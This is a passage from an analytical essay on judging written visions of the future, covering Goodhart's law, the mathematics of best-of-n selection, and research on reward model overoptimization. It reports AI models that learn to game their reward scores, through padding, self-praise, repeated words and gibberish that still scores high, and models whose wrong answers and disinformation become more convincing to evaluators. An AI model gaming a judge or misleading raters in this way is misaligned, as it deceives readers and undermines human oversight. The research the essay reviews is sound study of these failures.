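Ada scores both versions three points higher than Ben does, and rewording them won't close that gap. They want different things, or perhaps Ada is a more generous marker. The wording does lead each of them to give the warm version one extra point, which leaves their disagreement the same size. Raters can agree perfectly and still all be too generous to the same text, so a study that measured only how far they agree would miss the effect of the prose.

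Some disagreements fit neither description. Ada may have pictured elected Stewards while Ben pictured a hereditary clique, so they rated different valleys. If their scores converge once someone tells them both how Hallin chooses its Stewards, they disagreed because of what they pictured, not because of their values. A text can also change what a reader values, as Yudkowsky's story seems to have done to him. One could check whether the reader still holds the new opinion after reading a plain restatement a week later. Nussbaum would object that the restatement leaves out what justified the change, and for some visions she may be right.

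None of these arguments settles how appeal and substance are related among the visions that people actually rate. They may be positively correlated, because the writers who think hardest about a world also describe it best. They may be unrelated, because a language model can write equally well about any world. Or they may be negatively correlated, because the easiest way to make a world attractive is to leave out the people who object to it, and because the best worlds contain something that today's readers can't stand.

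## What selecting for high ratings does to quality

The relationship between appeal and substance matters most when people choose a vision by its rating, as in a contest or best-of-n selection. The usual warning against this is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart published the idea in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern wording to 1996. The law is too vague for a jury to work out how much worse its choice will be, or whether picking an entry at random would be better.

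### The best of a hundred drafts

Write a vision's score as

S = V + A,

where V is its substance and A is everything else that affects the score. A is mainly appeal, but in this calculation it also includes noise and any mistakes readers make when they fill in gaps. Suppose a writer produces n independent drafts, V and A follow normal distributions (bell curves) that may be correlated, and someone keeps the draft with the highest S.

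The winner's score will be above average by SD(S) × m(n), where SD is the standard deviation and m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.54 for ten drafts, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Each extra point of score comes with Cov(V, S) / Var(S) points of substance on average. That is the slope of the line that best predicts V from S, with the covariance (Cov) measuring how far the two rise and fall together and the variance (Var) being the square of the standard deviation. Multiplying the two gives

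expected gain in V = Cov(V, S) / SD(S) × m(n),

compared with a draft picked at random. Because S = V + A, the covariance on top equals Var(V) + Cov(V, A).

If SD(V) = 1 and SD(A) = 2, A varies twice as much as substance. This is realistic for a single reader. If readers agreed only about substance, the earlier estimate of 0.18 for the reliability of one person's story ratings would imply an SD(A) of about 2.1. If V and A are uncorrelated, Cov(V, S) is 1 and SD(S) is √5, or about 2.24. The best of 100 drafts therefore gains 2.51 / 2.24, or about 1.12, in substance.

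| Correlation between V and A | Gain in V, best of 100 | Gain in A, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1.90 | 4.74 |
| 0 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 4.34 |
| −0.6 | −0.31 | 4.35 |

When appeal and substance are uncorrelated, the winner's score is 5.61 points above average, but only a fifth of that is substance. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. The winning vision is still more than one standard deviation better in substance than a random one, but a perfect judge would have picked one 2.51 standard deviations better.

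Selection lowers substance on average only if Cov(V, S) is negative, which happens when the correlation between V and A is below −SD(V)/SD(A), or −0.5 here. If A varied less than V, no correlation could be low enough, so selection would always raise substance on average. Writing more drafts increases both the gain in the first two rows of the table and the loss in the last.

Inflated ratings do not by themselves make selection harmful. If a judge gives every vision three extra points for its appeal, the ranking stays the same. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the same point about any score that equals true quality plus a constant. When appeal differs between visions, the choice becomes less accurate, but it is worse than a random draw only if the more appealing visions have considerably less substance.

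Averaging many readers' scores recovers part of this loss. Suppose noise contributes 3 of A's variance of 4, and appeal that affects all readers equally contributes the other 1. With 25 readers per draft, the noise variance falls to 0.12, and the best of 100 uncorrelated drafts gains 1.72 in substance instead of 1.12. Even an unlimited number of readers would raise the gain only to 1.77.

### When the highest scores are the least reliable

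With normal distributions, the relationship between score and substance is the same at the top of the range as everywhere else. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a paper on why chatbots trained on human preferences tend to agree with their users, give an exact formula that doesn't require this. For any bounded measure of quality V,

expected gain in V = n × Cov(V, U^(n−1)),

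where U is the draft's percentile by score, written as a number from 0 to 1. With 100 drafts, U is raised to the 99th power, which gives about 0.37 for a draft at the 99th percentile, 0.006 at the 95th and practically nothing at the median. Only the relationship near the top matters, since the best of 100 comes from the top 5% of the writer's output more than 99% of the time.

A score can therefore be very accurate overall and still lead to bad choices. Suppose a draft's substance equals its score percentile for the bottom 95% of drafts, then falls steadily from 0.95 to 0 over the top 5%, perhaps because those drafts got their scores by leaving out everything difficult. The correlation between score and substance is still 0.90, so the judge would look reliable to anyone checking it on a random sample.

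| Number of drafts | Average substance of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.19 |

Six drafts are the ideal number here, and the best of 100 is far worse than a random pick.

Khalaf and colleagues built a similar flaw into an experiment with 60,000 texts from a small language model. Their score matched true quality except at the very top, where higher scores meant lower quality. As the number of drafts grew, the true quality of the highest-scoring one rose and then fell. When the flaw affected only the top 5% of texts, a rule that sometimes picked a lower-scoring draft beat always picking the highest-scoring one (best-of-n) by about 10%, from around 50 drafts onward.

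Khalaf and colleagues also describe four possible patterns as n grows: quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. These are the only possibilities if quality changes direction at most once as the score increases. They state the result without that condition, but a more irregular relationship between score and quality could produce several turning points. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes their work as showing that a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods. That is too strong. As Wahi notes, an imperfect score doesn't force any one of the four patterns.

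### Rare but enormous errors

Selecting for high ratings can also fail to find substance when appeal is unrelated to it, if appeal is occasionally enormous. If two people's heights add up to four metres, both are probably tall, but if their wealth adds up to ten billion pounds, one is probably a billionaire and the other could be anyone. Wealth is heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

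Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the same thing can happen to scores. If A is heavy-tailed, independent of V and sufficiently more prone to extreme values than V, then as the cut-off score rises, the average substance of texts above it returns to the average for all texts. A very high score then almost always comes from a huge error. If A is independent of V and has light enough tails, and V has no upper limit, average substance instead rises without limit.

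For example, suppose V follows a standard bell curve and the chance that A exceeds any number a above 1 is 1/a².

| Minimum score | Share of texts that reach it | Their average substance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.02 |

Being moderately selective about ratings improves quality, but choosing only the very highest-rated texts barely helps. The selected texts are still never worse than average. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a forum post on the same mathematics, concludes that people shouldn't optimise too hard when the error is heavy-tailed but can optimise as hard as they like when it is light-tailed.

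Real scores seem to be light-tailed, which is the safer case. Kwa and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to score 16,000 texts written by a language model, and the scores were approximately normally distributed. This suggests that the errors were light-tailed too, though it doesn't prove it. Marks out of ten can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense because they have a ceiling. The danger is greater for reward models whose scores have no upper limit, especially if a generator can search for unusual phrases that raise the score sharply.

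But light tails are reassuring only if the errors are independent of substance. Kwa and colleagues give an example of a judge who rates very good and very bad texts perfectly but makes large errors about middling ones. The errors average zero at every level of substance, so the judge is unbiased in the ordinary sense. Yet almost all the highest scores go to middling texts, because a huge error in a text's favour is more common than a text good enough to deserve the same score. A judge of visions could easily be like this, since nearly everyone recognises a paradise or a death camp, but a valley like Hallin is much easier to misjudge.

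### Cheap appeal and missing criteria

Best-of-n selection only picks from existing drafts and doesn't change how the writer writes. When writers learn what the judge likes, or developers train a generator on the scores, the drafts themselves change. The writer then has to decide where to put limited effort.

Suppose that x hours of work on the world produce substance of √x, and y hours on the prose produce appeal of 3√y. Both have diminishing returns, but the same number of hours produces three times as much appeal as substance. With ten hours in total, a writer gets the highest score by spending one hour on the world and nine on the prose, which produces substance of 1 and appeal of 9. Spending all ten hours on the world would have produced substance of about 3.2. For a language model, the limit may be the length of the text, since each sentence about the walnut trees takes the place of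 one about how to remove a Steward.

This also shows why the correlation between appeal and substance can vary between batches of drafts. Drafts with more appeal will have less substance if the drafts differ only in how the writer divided the ten hours, but more substance if they differ mainly in how many hours the writer spent.

Selecting for high ratings can raise scores without improving quality. Wahi reports that an automated revision of a model's instructions raised its pass rate with an LLM judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new instructions had the model use the judge's preferred vocabulary, but its precision at the actual task of finding defects did not change.

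A score can also leave out something that matters, as the Iowa State rubric does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) with a world where resources are limited and people care about several features, but the optimiser's target includes only some of them. Their example is a social media feed with four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designers measure only the first two. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. The table shows three points such a feed could pass through.

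| Stage | Each measured feature | Each unmeasured feature | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Middle | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the higher score reflects a real improvement, because the measured features were scarce and the others plentiful. Later, each further gain in the score does more harm to the unmeasured features than it is worth. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, anyone who keeps pursuing a fixed, incomplete target will eventually make things arbitrarily bad. The conditions are roughly that no feature can rise forever unless another falls, that such trade-offs eventually stop being worthwhile, and that at least one unmeasured feature can get bad enough. They also show that this loss can be avoided if the optimiser holds the unmeasured features constant, or if people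 keep updating the target as conditions change.

This result applies more directly to building a world than to describing one. A real valley has limited land and labour, but an author can give Hallin full granaries, loyal friends and complete freedom just by adding words. If the judges give no marks for freedom, the author will probably not mention it. The score then doesn't show whether the people of Hallin have a lot of freedom or none.

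### Marketing worlds

Stuart Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014) applies Goodhart's law to whole worlds. He imagines people searching through possible futures and bringing about the one they like best. Some of these would be what he calls siren worlds, which look irresistible but conceal terrible suffering. Others would be marketing worlds, which may contain no hidden evil but are designed entirely to impress whoever inspects them. In a genuinely good world, resources go towards making it good rather than impressive, so it is unlikely to look the best. Armstrong concludes that an unlimited search would end in a siren or marketing world, and that it would be safer to look at fewer worlds or to accept any world that seems good enough.

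A commenter agreed that the best-looking world is probably not the best world, but denied that it must be worse than a random world that clears a lower bar. Lowering the bar lets in both better and worse worlds. The commenter argued that if the inspection criteria are people's best estimate of what is good, the top-ranked world is still the best bet.

The examples above show when each of them is right. In the normal example with no correlation, taking the best of 100 drafts gains 1.12 in substance, while taking a random draft from those that score above the median gains only 0.36, as the commenter would expect. In the example where the top 5% of drafts go wrong, the best of 100 has an average substance of 0.19, compared with 0.70 for a random draft from above the median. A lower threshold therefore finds better worlds only if substance falls near the top of the scoring range, and that requires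 a separate argument.

Armstrong replied that making a world look good takes resources away from making it good, much as the world with the most bananas probably has no apples. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later formalised this trade-off. The commenter suggested another reason to prefer a random acceptable world, that the search might favour plausible ones. People try to bring about futures they would like, so plausible worlds may already be better than average in ways the criteria miss.

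Armstrong also gave an example in which one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. A random search of 10^102 worlds will almost certainly find some acceptable ones and no impostors. But this works only because the impostors are so much rarer than the acceptable worlds.

Attractive descriptions of bad worlds are probably not rare. A competent writer can make almost any world look attractive in a page, so a batch of a hundred drafts may well include several misleading ones. Armstrong's inspectors are harder to fool because they can look anywhere in a world, so the entire world would have to be deceptive. They also get exactly the world they saw, whereas a reader doesn't know which of the many worlds that fit a description they are choosing.

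In other ways, choosing a description is safer than choosing a world. One commenter doubted that anyone could search whole worlds, because nobody has the computing power to simulate them. In Armstrong's thought experiment, the chosen world comes into existence, while the winning entry in a writing contest only gets a prize, so there is still time to ask its author about the Stewards.

### Measured over-optimisation

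Machine learning researchers had often seen too much training against a reward model make the output worse, but human ratings cost too much for them to measure the effect carefully. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a reward model of six billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the true quality of a text. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of texts. They then used the smaller models' scores to select texts or train a language model, and measured how the gold model's scores changed.

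The gold score generally rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

Here d measures how far selection has moved the texts from the generator's usual output, α is how quickly they improve at first, and β is how quickly the improvement fades. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Because d grows slowly, from 1.9 with 100 drafts to 3.2 with 60,000, passing the peak can take a very large number of drafts. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, where the generator changes, the curve was R = d(α − β ln d). Larger reward models and more training data generally gave better gold scores.

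Gao and colleagues point out that normally distributed, independent error can't explain the fall, since it would only slow the gains, as in the first example above. They think the fall happened mainly because the winning texts were unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the model might keep rewarding length after it had stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues, who found no sign of heavy tails in most of their tests, also suspect that the errors depend on quality.

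*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) examines methods that train a generator directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, these methods get worse in much the same way when training changes the generator too much. The survey also reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last. Work cited in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that using several reward models together reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. A panel of judges with similar tastes would probably have the same limitation.

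The 2022 experiment used GPT-3-era models and everyday requests, so we can learn little from its values of α and β about how many drafts of a utopia would be too many. For visions of the future, a bigger limitation is that the experiment treats the gold model as the truth. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, this leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what they really want, including cases where an answer only appears to be what they asked for. Suppose human raters are too fond of scenes like supper under the walnut trees, and a reward model learns to copy their ratings perfectly. As selection got stronger, the raters' scores for the winning visions would never fall, even if the visions were getting worse.

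## What happens when writing models are trained on approval

Training on the scores, unlike best-of-n selection, changes the model that writes the drafts, so features of the winning drafts in one round become more common in the next.

### One training step

Suppose developers have a reward model that predicts which visions people prefer, and they want a generator that writes visions people like. They give the generator a prompt, such as "Describe life in Hallin in 2070", and it writes four drafts. The reward model scores them 2.0, 3.0, 3.5 and 5.5. In a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training program works out how far each draft is above or below the average of its group. In the simplest version this figure, called the advantage, is

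A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_G) / G,

where r_i is the score of draft i and G is the number of drafts. The average here is 3.5, so the advantages are −1.5, −0.5, 0 and +2.0. The program then makes a small adjustment to the generator's parameters. The words of the fourth draft become slightly more likely in response to similar prompts, and the words of the first two become slightly less likely. Then the generator writes new drafts and the cycle starts again.

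Each score covers a whole draft, so a single training step can't separate one sentence's effect on the score from another's. If the fourth draft contains both a rule for voting out the Stewards and a supper under the walnut trees, both become more likely. Over many drafts, though, if suppers raise the score more reliably than voting rules do, suppers will become more common and may replace the voting rules.

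The scoring also compares each draft only with others in its group. Once every draft includes a supper, having one neither helps nor hurts a draft's score. The scores then create no pressure to drop the habit, even though someone reading fifty of the results would find it tiresome.

### Stories that all turn galactic

The experiment closest to written visions used short stories. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a general-purpose language model to write stories from prompts. A reward model that other researchers had trained on people's preferences between stories scored the results. At each of 200 training steps, the language model wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts, or about 100,000 stories in all.

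To find out whether the stories were improving, Baldo and colleagues saved copies of the generator during training and tested them on EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3. Each copy wrote 96 stories, and the language model GLM 5.2 scored each story from 0 to 20 on 22 criteria. Nine of the criteria describe faults, so higher scores on those count against the story. The benchmark is independent of the reward model, but it doesn't measure what human readers think.

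| Training | Best benchmark score (out of 100) | Benchmark score at step 200 | Average reward-model score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Reward model with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while the benchmark score reached 58.9 and then fell to 54.8, much like the curves Gao and colleagues measured. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. This is the paper's most convincing result because anyone can check for a word without relying on a judge's taste.

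A related change appeared in the notes the model writes to itself before it answers. The share of these notes that named r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum where the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%. Baldo and colleagues treat this as one more repeated pattern. One would also expect this rise if thinking about a particular audience helped the model write what that audience had rewarded, though the experiment doesn't test this.

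The second row of the table shows the results of their remedy, which they call Dynalize. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent stories along with their scores and looks for faults in the ones that scored above their group's average. It can add a fault to a list only if it finds the fault in stories from at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every new story against the list, and the training score becomes

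reward-model score − 0.5 × number of listed faults.

A story that scores 12 but has three of the faults drops to 10.5 and loses to a story that scores 11 and has none of them. A fault comes off the list when the model stops producing it.

GLM 5.2 listed 15 faults over the whole run. One was "circular pseudo-profound dialogue", in which characters trade dramatic lines that contradict each other or go nowhere. In the paper's example, someone who wants to die is told that they are already dead. Several other faults were kinds of padding, such as revelations that each set off another, or an epilogue that keeps restating the theme after the story is over. The stories also tended toward enormous stakes, such as a sheep whose existence prevents the destruction of a continent. GLM 5.2's instructions mentioned length inflation as a typical trick, so it is unsurprising that it found some.

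Two of the faults resemble those of bad utopias. In one, an opponent gives up their whole position after a short speech, often in tears. As in Hallin's "The old quarrels are over", the conflict disappears without anyone resolving it. In the other, the story drops its premise and follows the hero's movement as it grows over decades into a global institution, until it "reads as a TED-talk outline rather than fiction". Penalizing this second fault could make visions of the future worse. The Future of Life Institute's contest asked teams to describe how institutions change over decades, and a generator that avoided the subject would leave that out of its timelines, even though its stories would improve.

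With the penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and was still 60.5 at the end, although the reward-model score was 1.26 points lower than in the unpenalised run. If the reward model's scores work in the usual way, that gap means it predicted that people would prefer the unpenalised run's stories about 78% of the time.

GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also scored the benchmark, so some of the final 5.7-point gain may come only from the generator learning to avoid what GLM 5.2 marks down. Baldo and colleagues checked for this in a parallel experiment that trained a model to reply in counselling conversations. The penalties also helped there according to two other LLM judges. The paper reports no such check for the stories.

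The counselling experiment also tested repairing the reward model. Baldo and colleagues used the faults they had found to build about 15,000 pairs that ranked a clean reply above a faulty one, and added them to the roughly 30,000 original training examples. When they trained a generator on the repaired reward model, its benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward climbed, and most of the faults were new. The repaired reward model was still as accurate on ordinary test pairs, at 78.6% against 78.5% before. Organisers who correct a judge that overrates communal suppers can therefore expect the next generator's writing to contain something else that the judge overrates.

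Baldo and colleagues point out that Dynalize can catch only what the model writes. This limitation matters more for visions than for stories. Dynalize can pick up a word like "galactic" in the drafts, but not the lack of a rule for removing a Steward. A reviewer looking for what the winning drafts have in common could easily overlook an omission they all share.

### Padding, self-praise and gibberish

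Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba found different habits with a different reward model. In *Writing-Zero*, they trained two versions of the same base model to write, mostly in Chinese. One learned from an ordinary reward model that gives each text a single score. The other learned from a judge that compares two drafts, writes a critique and then scores both. In the second version's training, each draft in a group had to beat another picked at random from the same group.

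The version trained on single scores wrote texts that were 45% longer on average. Explanations of why its own work was good made up 22% of the length of its texts, compared with less than 5% for the version trained on comparisons. Jia and colleagues describe this as common in trained writing models, which add long accounts of how perfectly they have met the user's request even when they haven't. A vision that did the same would close by assuring readers that Hallin is free, fair and sustainable, and a rater in a hurry might give marks for these asserted results.

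The same model's output then turned into largely unreadable gibberish, yet the model scored 8.87 on an automated test called WritingBench, the highest of any model in the comparison. A reward model that the team had built from human annotations gave it only 2.83, compared with 3.84 for the version trained on comparisons. So automated benchmarks can fail in the same way as the rewards they are meant to check, which is another reason for caution about the benchmark in the story experiment.

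The judge that produced the better writing model was worse at predicting human preferences than the single-score reward model. On pairs of creative texts, the judge agreed with people 57.5% of the time and the reward model 64.7%. On everyday writing, the figures were 54.8% and 62.8%. A contest organiser who picked a judge by its agreement with human raters, as people usually do, would therefore have picked the reward model, which led to gibberish. The two writing models were also trained with different procedures, so the choice of judge may not fully explain the difference in their writing.

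### Training that people considered an improvement

Approval can also teach a model to write better. Jia and colleagues applied their comparison method to a second model, which had already learned from example texts, and asked people to compare its writing before and after this training on 166 prompts. People preferred the later writing 47 times and the earlier writing 13 times, and had no preference in the other 106 cases. When the comparison was with a version trained on single scores, people preferred the comparison-trained model 28 times and the other version 18 times, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

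The gains were much larger in a study of Chinese greetings, the short messages people send at New Year or when a friend buys a car. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with an LLM judge that marked each greeting as good or bad. Trained human evaluators scored the greetings on language, creativity, emotional effect, cultural fit and richness. The share they rated good enough rose from 57.6% before the model was trained to 95.0% after for popular occasions, and from 53.8% to 92.4% for less common ones.

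The judge's own ratings for popular occasions rose from 56.0% to 96.6%, so almost all of the improvement it measured was real by human standards. Showing the model good examples without a judge had already achieved 90.0% and 86.2%, so the judge helped but was not essential.

Greetings are an easy case because their purpose is to please the reader, and they don't describe anything they could misrepresent. Raters of a vision would notice better prose, as the evaluators of the greetings did, but they would find it harder to spot a change in the world the vision describes. Greetings are also too short for an epilogue or a chain of revelations.

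### Pitches, campaign statements and posts

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two eight-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, to win over an audience, and then checked the content of what they wrote. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different life stories. For each product, candidate or article, these simulated people compared two texts and explained their choices, and the model then trained on the text that most of them had picked. In one version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience would say.

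With text feedback, the trained models beat the untrained versions 50.5% to 57.5% of the time, depending on the task. GPT-4o then looked for several kinds of fault in the texts, and people checked a sample of its decisions.

| Share of texts with the fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
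| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encourages harm | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

El and Zou present the changes as relative increases. The most striking is a 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's posts, from about 17 posts to 49 across 1,024 test articles. The change is real, but most posts still contained no disinformation, and the number of Llama posts with disinformation fell from about 80 to 57.

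The individual errors were often small. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article had reported at least 78. One might expect such errors from a model that has learned to sound specific. The models made them even though their instructions told them to stay truthful.

It isn't clear that the false claims won the audience over. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but hardly won any more often. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, education and income instead of life stories, populism and misrepresentation rose again. On average, election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of harm fell slightly, so the results for disinformation seem to depend on the audience.

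El and Zou also tested one of the trained models on people. Participants compared two product descriptions and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained Llama's version 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% win rate with simulated customers. Training on a simulated audience can therefore produce text that appeals to a real one, at least for electronics. El and Zou acknowledge that a model might also win simulated votes by matching the simulated audience's own style, which would fit Heilig's suggestion that GPT-5 learned to please other models.

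### Persuasive conversations with less accurate facts

In the largest study of this kind, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation. The researchers then checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, using a language model whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers.

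To make the models more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. The chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the reward model picked one. This method, called best-of-n selection, doesn't train the chatbot itself. With open-weight Llama models, it moved opinions a further 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. With commercial models, it increased persuasion by only about 0.6 points, possibly because their replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

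Hackenburg and colleagues also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations. The models' claims became 4.9 points more accurate, but the models didn't become reliably more persuasive. So learning from successful examples doesn't always make a model less honest.

Information persuaded people most. Chatbots instructed to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from political psychology, including recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction. But the instruction to supply facts made some of the most persuasive chatbots less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions.

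The errors don't seem to be what made the chatbots persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The more persuasive chatbots were probably less accurate because they tried to produce as many supporting facts as possible and ran out of true ones. In the conditions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, chatbots made about 22 checkable claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across the study.

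Chatbots have improved since then. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that AI was more persuasive.

People read a vision rather than converse with it, and in two comparisons by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation was 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. But if raters reward information as these participants did, a generator trained on their ratings would write visions full of dates, figures and inventions, with little of the lyricism of the second Ansel passage.

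That would look like substance, and some of it would be, but a fact-checker can't look up what happens in 2041. Readers may also commit the conjunction fallacy, judging a detailed forecast more likely than a simpler one even though each added event lowers its probability. If each event independently has a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all of them happen is about 53% for six events and 10% for 22.

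### Wrong answers that became more convincing

The claim that training on approval teaches models to mislead people is usually based on an earlier experiment. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using a reward model built from human preferences. The models either answered questions about long passages, giving an argument for each answer, or wrote short programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to check an answer and ten to check a program, and the researchers knew which were right.

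In one version, the reward model was trained on data from a public website where users pick the better of two chatbot answers. After training, the share of answers that evaluators approved rose by 9.4 percentage points, although the answers were hardly more accurate. Evaluators accepted 70.2% of wrong answers, up from 46.7% before training. For wrong programs, the acceptance rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but afterwards its inventions were more believable and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves.

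In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported that the question-answering results may be largely due to bugs. According to the ICLR Blogposts version of their critique, the reward model was given the question, the possible answers and the argument, but not the passage the question was about. The generator was given the passage, but cut so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Since neither model had enough information to identify the right answer, training could only make the arguments sound more convincing. When the critics fixed these problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. In a forum post about the critique, they add that they don't dispute the general idea that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive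 to mislead people.

The critics are right that the experiment is a poor model of how companies train chatbots to answer questions, but it is a good model of rating utopias. Someone judging the description of Hallin can't check it against the valley, just as the reward model couldn't check the argument against the passage. Engineers could fix the reward model's problem by giving it the passage, but the person judging Hallin will only ever have the text. The experiment is therefore a reasonable, though accidental, illustration of what happens when a judge can reward only how convincing a text sounds. It can't show how strong the effect would be for visions, where at least some flaws are visible in the text.

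### Training on ratings of utopias

None of these experiments trained a generator on ratings of utopias. The closest one used short stories and did not assess whether the societies in them would be good places to live. When the model's benchmark score fell, an LLM judge found that the storytelling had gotten worse.

The safest prediction is that visions would become repetitive. This happened with both stories and counselling replies, where the share that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. People who rate visions one at a time would hardly notice. Each vision might deserve its score, but someone who wanted a hundred different futures to choose from would get a hundred very similar ones.

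It is harder to predict whether the worlds themselves would get worse. In the studies that could check content against a source or the facts, the content usually got worse by a few percentage points, but Llama's social media posts improved. The texts in those studies started from something fixed, such as a product or a news story, whereas a model that invents a valley can change the valley as well as its description. If raters reliably rewarded good institutions, training could in principle lead the model to invent better valleys. This possibility is the main reason not to assume that training on approval must fail.

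Raters may have conflicting preferences about utopias, though. The persuasion study suggests that they would respond to specific information, while Karnofsky's survey suggests that they dislike being told how everyone must live. A model could satisfy both preferences by being specific about uncontroversial things and vague about who is in charge. It would give the date when the river was clean again, the number of walnut trees and the name of the heart drug, but say only that the Stewards look after everything else. To check for this, researchers could count how many visions from the start and end of training explain how people can remove their rulers.

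## Ways to score substance separately from style

Counting the visions that explain how to remove a ruler is a crude measure, but beautiful sentences can't inflate it. Other methods try to remove only the part of the judge's opinion that depends on the wording. They change the text before the judge reads it, change the judge's instructions, or correct the scores afterwards. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on research ideas, stories and chatbot answers.

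### Rewriting every entry in the same plain form

An organiser can rewrite all the entries in one plain style and show the judges only the rewrites. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) did this in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* to compare research ideas from an AI system with ideas from 49 human experts. The experts and the AI filled in the same template, with fields such as the problem, the proposed method and a step-by-step experiment plan. An LLM then rewrote each proposal in a common style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI's proposals from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The 79 researchers who reviewed the proposals blind rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the experts' ideas, and a preference for one writing style can't easily explain that result.

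A template for visions could have fields for who governs, how people replace them, and what produced each good result. The passage about Hallin would come out roughly like this:

> In 2070, the Stewards govern Hallin and run its water, grain and clinics. Past conflicts are over, and everyone eats together at dusk. The claimed results are no locked doors, hunger or loneliness. The description omits how people choose or remove Stewards and how the conflicts ended.

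The walnut trees are gone, and the gaps are now hard to miss.

The main objection to rewriting is that it can remove substance along with style. For example, a careless rewriter would treat the walk to the shore in the lyrical Ansel passage as scenery and cut it, which would also remove the sign that people are healthy at ninety-five.

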